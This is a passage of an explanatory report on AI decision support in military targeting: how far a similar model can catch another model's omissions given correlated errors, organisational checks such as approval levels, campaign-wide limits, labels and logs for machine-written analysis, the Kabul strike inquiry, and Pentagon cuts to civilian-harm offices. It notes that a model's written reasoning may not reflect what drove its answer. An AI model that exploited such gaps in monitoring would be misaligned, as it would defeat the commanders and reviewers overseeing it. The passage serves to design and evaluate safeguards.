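A model that reviews advice drafted by a similar model may miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Buying the reviewing model from another supplier may therefore help less than an army would expect.

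How much a challenger helps depends on why the first model missed a consequence. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations omit an important consequence, and that a challenger finds 60% of the omissions its data allow it to find. If its data cover all 20, it will find 12 and miss 8. But if 15 of them depend on facts missing from the data, such as who paid for a bridge, it will find only 3 of the other 5 and miss 17 in total. In that case, giving the challenger diplomatic reports and harvest dates would help more than giving it a better model.

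The same model, or a similar one, could still be useful if the problem was the question, such as when staff asked it only to rank strikes. In a new session, staff could ask the model for a premortem, telling it to imagine that the bridge has fallen and the campaign is going worse, and to explain why. They should write their own explanations first, so that the model's list adds to their thinking instead of replacing it. Language models are a poor substitute for human opponents in a wargame, at least if they resemble older models, which simulated pacifists and sociopaths in much the same way.

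Too many objections would also be a problem. If a model raises ten against each of 40 targets and an officer spends a minute on each objection, reading them takes six hours and 40 minutes. An army could test whether the objections are worth that time by running the model on old plans whose unwelcome consequences it already knows, provided the plans are secret enough not to be in the model's training data. It would mix in plans that went well, give the model only what the planners knew at the time, and count the consequences the model found and its false alarms. It would then compare these results with those of officers running a premortem on the same plans.

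## Which organisational rules bring strategic judgement to bear in time?

An officer who realises that destroying a bridge will anger an ally can prevent the strike only if someone with authority hears the warning before the aircraft arrive. Organisational rules determine who must ask for such warnings, who can stop a strike, and how long others must wait.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Likely cost in time |
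|---|---|---|
| Separate legal and policy advice | The commander and both advisers | Minutes for a simple target, days for a disputed one |
| Approval levels that rise with political risk | Officers who would otherwise decide alone | A phone call, or days if ministers disagree |
| A limit for the whole campaign | Everyone who approves its strikes | Almost none until the limit is close |
| Labels on machine-written passages | People who write reports and people who act on them | Seconds to add, minutes to check |
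| Measuring results against aims | Campaign staff | None before a strike, weeks of analysis afterwards |
| Reviews of failures | Investigators and those who must change procedures | Weeks or months |

The times are rough estimates.

### "Could we?" and "should we?"

In a British headquarters, a legal adviser tells the commander whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether forces should carry it out. If the target were a fuel depot near a border, the lawyer would check that it is a military target and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The policy adviser would ask how the neighbouring government would respond if its lorry drivers were killed. The lawyer can correctly advise that a strike is lawful even when the policy adviser considers it disastrous.

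The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) explains that policy is distinct from law and may be stricter. A commander can ask the ministry to relax a policy limit, but nobody can waive a legal obligation. Separating policy from law therefore makes it likely that someone will ask the strategic question, but the commander makes the decision and can ignore the advisers' answer.

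British rules can also restrict allies. Staff abroad must alert the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs operations from Britain, to any target that conflicts with Britain's strategic objectives. A British board must approve planned missions that allies launch from British territory or that depend on direct British help, such as refuelling aircraft. Britain could therefore refuse to support a strike even if an ally's software had ranked the target first.

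The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) says that legal review of a planned target can involve several rounds. Advisers also need the right information. The Ministry of Defence warns that legal advice is likely to be wrong without it, and a policy adviser who has not heard about secret peace talks cannot object to killing one of the negotiators.

### Who may approve a strike

Armed forces usually let fairly junior commanders approve routine strikes but refer sensitive ones to more senior people. According to the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022), the chief of the force needs control of targeting because a tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect. In Britain, ministers and senior officials keep some of the most sensitive decisions for themselves (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, 2026).

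During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, proposed letting Air Marshal Brian Burridge, who commanded the British contingent, approve attacks on Saddam Hussein and his two sons. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, warned that the proposal put no limit on civilian casualties. He also thought it unwise to delegate approval of attacks on politically sensitive targets.

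Burridge consulted Hoon only after deciding that an attack was lawful and should go ahead. Hoon could then veto the attack, but he could not make Burridge's decision for him. Hoon explained that he had no time to take advice in the normal way. A veto of this kind is quicker than a full ministerial decision, but the minister hears only about attacks the commander already favours.

Tollast and colleagues argue that ministers became used to close involvement during years of counter-terrorism, when planned operations might come only every few weeks. Ministers could not keep this up in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, especially if the enemy was jamming communications. If an army carries out 300 strikes a day and a minister spends ten minutes on each referral, the minister needs five hours a day when officers refer 10% of strikes and one hour when they refer 2%.

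Ministers have to define precisely which strikes they want. Tollast and colleagues expect that junior commanders will still sometimes cause serious civilian harm or provoke escalation, and that ministers will face the political consequences. A British official told them that images of damage now reach social media at once, so people demand answers from ministers. This may make ministers less willing to delegate just when the fighting requires them to delegate more.

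The criteria for referring a strike matter as much as the seniority of the person who approves it. An officer who refers strikes only when the predicted civilian deaths exceed a limit might not refer the strike on the depot. Referral could also depend on the site's distance from a border or on whether it is foreign-owned. Software can check both in seconds if the data are current.

### A limit for the whole campaign

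Approval levels usually apply to one strike at a time, although risks can add up across strikes. Tollast and colleagues describe how staff should analyse the cumulative impact of their strikes and revise the plan if they are not having the expected effect. Because this analysis happens after the strikes, a headquarters would also need to set a limit in advance to prevent cumulative harm.

Each strike could count towards such a limit. If headquarters accepts a 5% chance of provoking a neighbouring state during the campaign, and each strike near the border carries an independent risk of 1%, five strikes bring the total to 4.9%. A sixth would bring it to 5.9%, so it would need approval from a senior commander, who would have to consider whether the gains still justify the risk.

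Because such probabilities are largely guesswork, a rule based on a simple count may be more practical. Ministers could require their approval for more than five strikes a month within ten kilometres of the border, or for destroying a town's last bridge. A count is still a proxy, and a military staff could stay within the limit while choosing the five most provocative targets. Allies would also have to share a single count, or each could carry out five strikes. Tollast and colleagues warn that allies with unconnected systems might hit the same target several times.

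The main advantage of a cumulative limit on political risk is that software can track the total and delay only the strikes that would exceed the limit. No published study appears to have tested such a limit.

### Labels on machine-written passages

The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 looked like any other intelligence report. A label could have shown commanders which passages a machine had written, which sources it had used, and whether an analyst had checked the text against them. Suppose a report contains 40 factual claims, six of them from a chatbot, and each takes five minutes to check. An officer could check just those six in half an hour, but would need three hours and 20 minutes to check all 40.

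A single label for a whole report would be less useful. If analysts use a language model to correct the grammar of every report, every report will carry the same warning and readers will soon ignore it. Labels can also disappear when another analyst copies or summarises a passage, so the rule has to apply to everyone who passes the information on.

In the Israeli targeting experiment, participants were warier of strikes based on information from software. This gives some reason to expect that labelling analysis as software-generated changes decisions, but a label might also make officers reject accurate analysis.

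In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for armed forces to also keep logs and the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. These records would help investigators, although a model's written reasoning does not always match what determined its answer. Neither labels nor logs would reveal a consequence that nobody had considered. For example, a correct, carefully labelled paragraph about a fuel depot can still fail to mention the neighbouring state.

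### Measuring results against aims

Britain is developing a Digital Targeting Web to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons. Tollast and colleagues report that slides from the project gave a goal in the form "XX targets in XX time", and that a European general hoped to identify 3,000 targets a day. They accept that such goals can make a force more lethal, but warn that staff may lose sight of how people will react. Their scepticism about fast targeting is more notable because four technology and defence companies helped to fund their research.

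To measure results against aims, a staff would write down a campaign's purpose before it begins, along with the signs that would show progress, the dates for checking them, and the results that would lead it to stop the campaign. For a strike on a bridge, it might track how many supplies reach the rebels, how many tips villagers provide, and whether an ally still supports the campaign, because a report that the bridge was destroyed would confirm only that the bomb had hit the target.

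Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, similarly recommends judging systems by the quality of decisions and by how well commanders can control escalation, but does not explain how to calculate either. To estimate what would have happened without a strike, armed forces could record strikes cancelled because of bad weather or broken aircraft, then compare what happened in those places with what happened after similar strikes that went ahead. This would not delay any strike, but it might take hundreds of cases to detect an effect.

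### The inquiry into the Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed it was carrying a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, examined what the analysts had seen and how they had interpreted it. He concluded that nobody had broken the law, but that poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had contributed to the mistake. The video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss at the time.

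Said recommended placing a red team in the strike cell to challenge its conclusions. He also recommended better information sharing and a review of how staff check for civilians. These changes address mistaken identification, but a challenger told to ask only whether the car contains a bomb might not ask how a strike on the right target would affect the wider campaign.

In War on the Rocks, Summers uses this review to argue that AI systems must remain auditable. Investigators could reconstruct the analysts' assumptions, but they can't learn as much from a system if nobody can trace how it reached a recommendation. Software could also make some investigations easier. If an army keeps the exact model, data and instructions, investigators can rerun the system and change one input at a time, which they can't do with an analyst's memory.

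Several organisations want reviews of errors involving AI to become routine. CSET recommends that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to record software flaws and user mistakes. Erskine's policy report in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* includes a proposal that armed forces be open about how they review AI errors, and suggests civilian-casualty reviews as a model.

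However, Said's review took about six weeks. An army hitting 300 targets a day would hit more than 12,000 in that time. It would therefore need a quick way to suspend a doubtful category of strikes while a review was under way.

### What happened to the offices with a wider view?

Britain's Iraq inquiry, which reported in 2016, criticised how the government prepared for the 2003 war. The Ministry of Defence responded with *The Good Operation*, a handbook of questions about an operation's aims, legal basis and likely consequences. It encourages staff to offer "reasonable challenge", which means questioning a plan without having to prove it will fail. Staff do this mostly during planning, so it need not delay individual strikes.

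The handbook gives a junior official a reason to speak up but no power to halt an operation. No published study appears to show whether the process has changed a major decision. According to Tollast and colleagues, the ministry has recently acknowledged weaknesses in its policies for preventing and responding to civilian harm.

The Pentagon created a larger organisation to reduce and respond to civilian harm. Its 2022 plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, including new staff, training, a shared database and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April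 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped the work.

The Pentagon also has an Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973 to compare the long-term strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals. The office is unrelated to Operational Net Assessment, the database method that Joint Forces Command used. In March 2025, Hegseth ordered the office closed, reassigned its staff and cancelled related contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). His spokesman said the same day that the department would rebuild the office in line with its priorities (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*).

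| Body or tool | In early 2025 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm steering committee | Had met seven times since December 2022 | No longer met |
| Civilian-harm database | Due to open in October 2025 | No funding |
| Civilian Protection Center | Operating | Had lost most of its staff |
| Civilian-harm policy | In force | Under review |
| Office of Net Assessment | Operating | Restored with a smaller budget |

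The evidence that the centre lost most of its staff is an unreleased Pentagon report, described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). At the same time, the centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. The evidence for the last row is thinner, as it comes from the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites a Washington Post report from October 2025.

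The law requires the Pentagon to have both the centre and a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes this in stronger terms, as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the law. A former official at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that understated the damage.

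The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The programme had limits even before the cuts. Lawfare cites two civil society groups that contrasted the programme's written commitments with American military support for Israel during the war in Gaza.

Civilian-harm staff could advise on a strike or a campaign, while the Office of Net Assessment typically looked 20 to 30 years ahead. CNAS (2025) argued that the government should urgently reconsider closing the office, because it gave the defence secretary independent assessments. Such an office could study how a rival usually responds to attacks on its trade, and planners could use that work in a crisis, but the office could not review the next day's targets.

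Cuts also affected the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a government audit that found a reorganisation had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests.

### Rapid adoption and the proposed safeguards

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth tells the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. He treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using systems imperfectly aligned with their users' intentions. He also aims to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's main projects is to develop AI agents for decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

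CSET proposes that units using decision support be certified regularly, that operators qualify on the software, and that commanders specify when and where their forces may use it. Regular certification could conflict with the 30-day goal. If certification took 60 days and the model changed every 30, a unit would always be using a model it had not been certified on. Testers could limit retesting to the most important checks after each update, but they would first have to know which behaviour the update might have changed.

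Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons covers systems that select or attack targets, but not software that recommends targets to people. They propose extending the directive to require that one named person be accountable for each attack involving such software, and that an operator carefully review every machine-generated target at every stage.

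Reviewing every target at high speed may mainly require more staff. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and an operator spends five minutes on each one at each of four stages, the reviews take about 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Adding them to a Maven cell of 20 would bring it to 62 people, still far fewer than the 2,000 in the 2003 cell. However, five minutes might be enough to check an address but not to assess how an ally will react.

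The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* puts more emphasis on time. The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge a system's output, compare it with another source and deliberate before acting. It is especially cautious about software that recommends a course of action or predicts what people will do. It also points to "tactical patience", the practice of slowing down to reduce civilian casualties, which an American army guide recommended in 2016.

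Erskine's report collects proposals from an Australian National University project involving more than 20 researchers. They mostly concern a government's decision to go to war, so they may not all suit a targeting cell. One proposal is to put experts in the subject in charge of the decision, because technicians may understand the software but not the crisis. Another is to preserve "slack", meaning spare time and capacity for problems the software wasn't designed to handle. A third is to have an independent regulator check that the armed forces assess risks properly.

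Annett prefers to build legal limits and escalation thresholds into the software, because occasional outside reviews can't keep up with it. For example, a program could automatically refer every target near a border to a more senior officer. This would be fast, but it would catch only the dangers its designers had thought of, so outside reviewers would still be useful for finding missing rules.

### Does added review lose battles?

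Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that they doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards. They often argued that Britain's enemies ignore these rules, and that slowing down to follow them therefore creates an unacceptable risk in battle. Their concern is strongest for moving targets. In the earlier example of a missile launcher that stays in one place for four hours, every extra 24 minutes of review reduces the chance of hitting it by ten percentage points.

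The team behind the Digital Targeting Web went further and made it a principle that safeguards "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards add steps, and so can't speed up targeting any more than friction can speed up a moving object. This is generally true of an extra review during an attack. But a safeguard can save time if it replaces a slower one. An agreed list of protected sites takes seconds to consult, while asking a minister about each site could take hours.

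Summers wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate AI into targeting, which judgements humans must make. Governments could also decide some strategic questions before a war. For example, ministers might prohibit strikes within ten kilometres of a neutral state, except on a launcher that is about to fire, and an officer could then apply the rule without consulting anyone.

This does not work for every consequence, because peace talks may begin during the war or an ally may change its mind. Lists also become outdated, as the strike on the school in Minab showed, so each restriction needs a renewal date and a person responsible for keeping it current. Somebody still needs time to think about decisions such as whether to kill a commander who is negotiating a ceasefire.

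### Evidence that these rules work

An order in Afghanistan provides some of the best evidence that a rule can make a difference. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces, restricted air strikes on homes. He warned his troops that they could win tactical victories but suffer strategic defeat if they alienated the population. The civilian deaths that the UN mission in Afghanistan attributed to international and Afghan government forces fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, while the number of American troops roughly tripled.

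The timing of the fall is consistent with the order having caused it, but other changes in tactics may have contributed. The fall also doesn't show that the order improved the chances of winning the war, since insurgent violence kept rising. Some soldiers complained that the restrictions denied them air support when they were under fire. The order probably saved civilian lives, but its military drawbacks and strategic benefit are much less certain.

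The evidence for the other rules is weaker. The Israeli experiment did not test labels on individual passages. The Kabul inquiry found plausible causes and remedies, but nobody has shown that the remedies prevented later mistakes. No published comparison appears to show how often approval levels, cumulative limits and the separation of legal and policy advice stop a harmful strike or delay a useful one. Tollast and colleagues also point to a lack of detailed public data on whether recent digital targeting has included enough checks.

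The Pentagon's inspector general counted how many planned actions the civilian-harm programme had completed but did not measure how many deaths it had prevented. Military officials told the inspector general that the cuts endangered missions and American personnel. They know the work well, but this was their professional judgement rather than a measured effect. Researchers would need consistent records of civilian harm from before and after the cuts to measure the effect, and the database that lost its funding could have helped to provide them.
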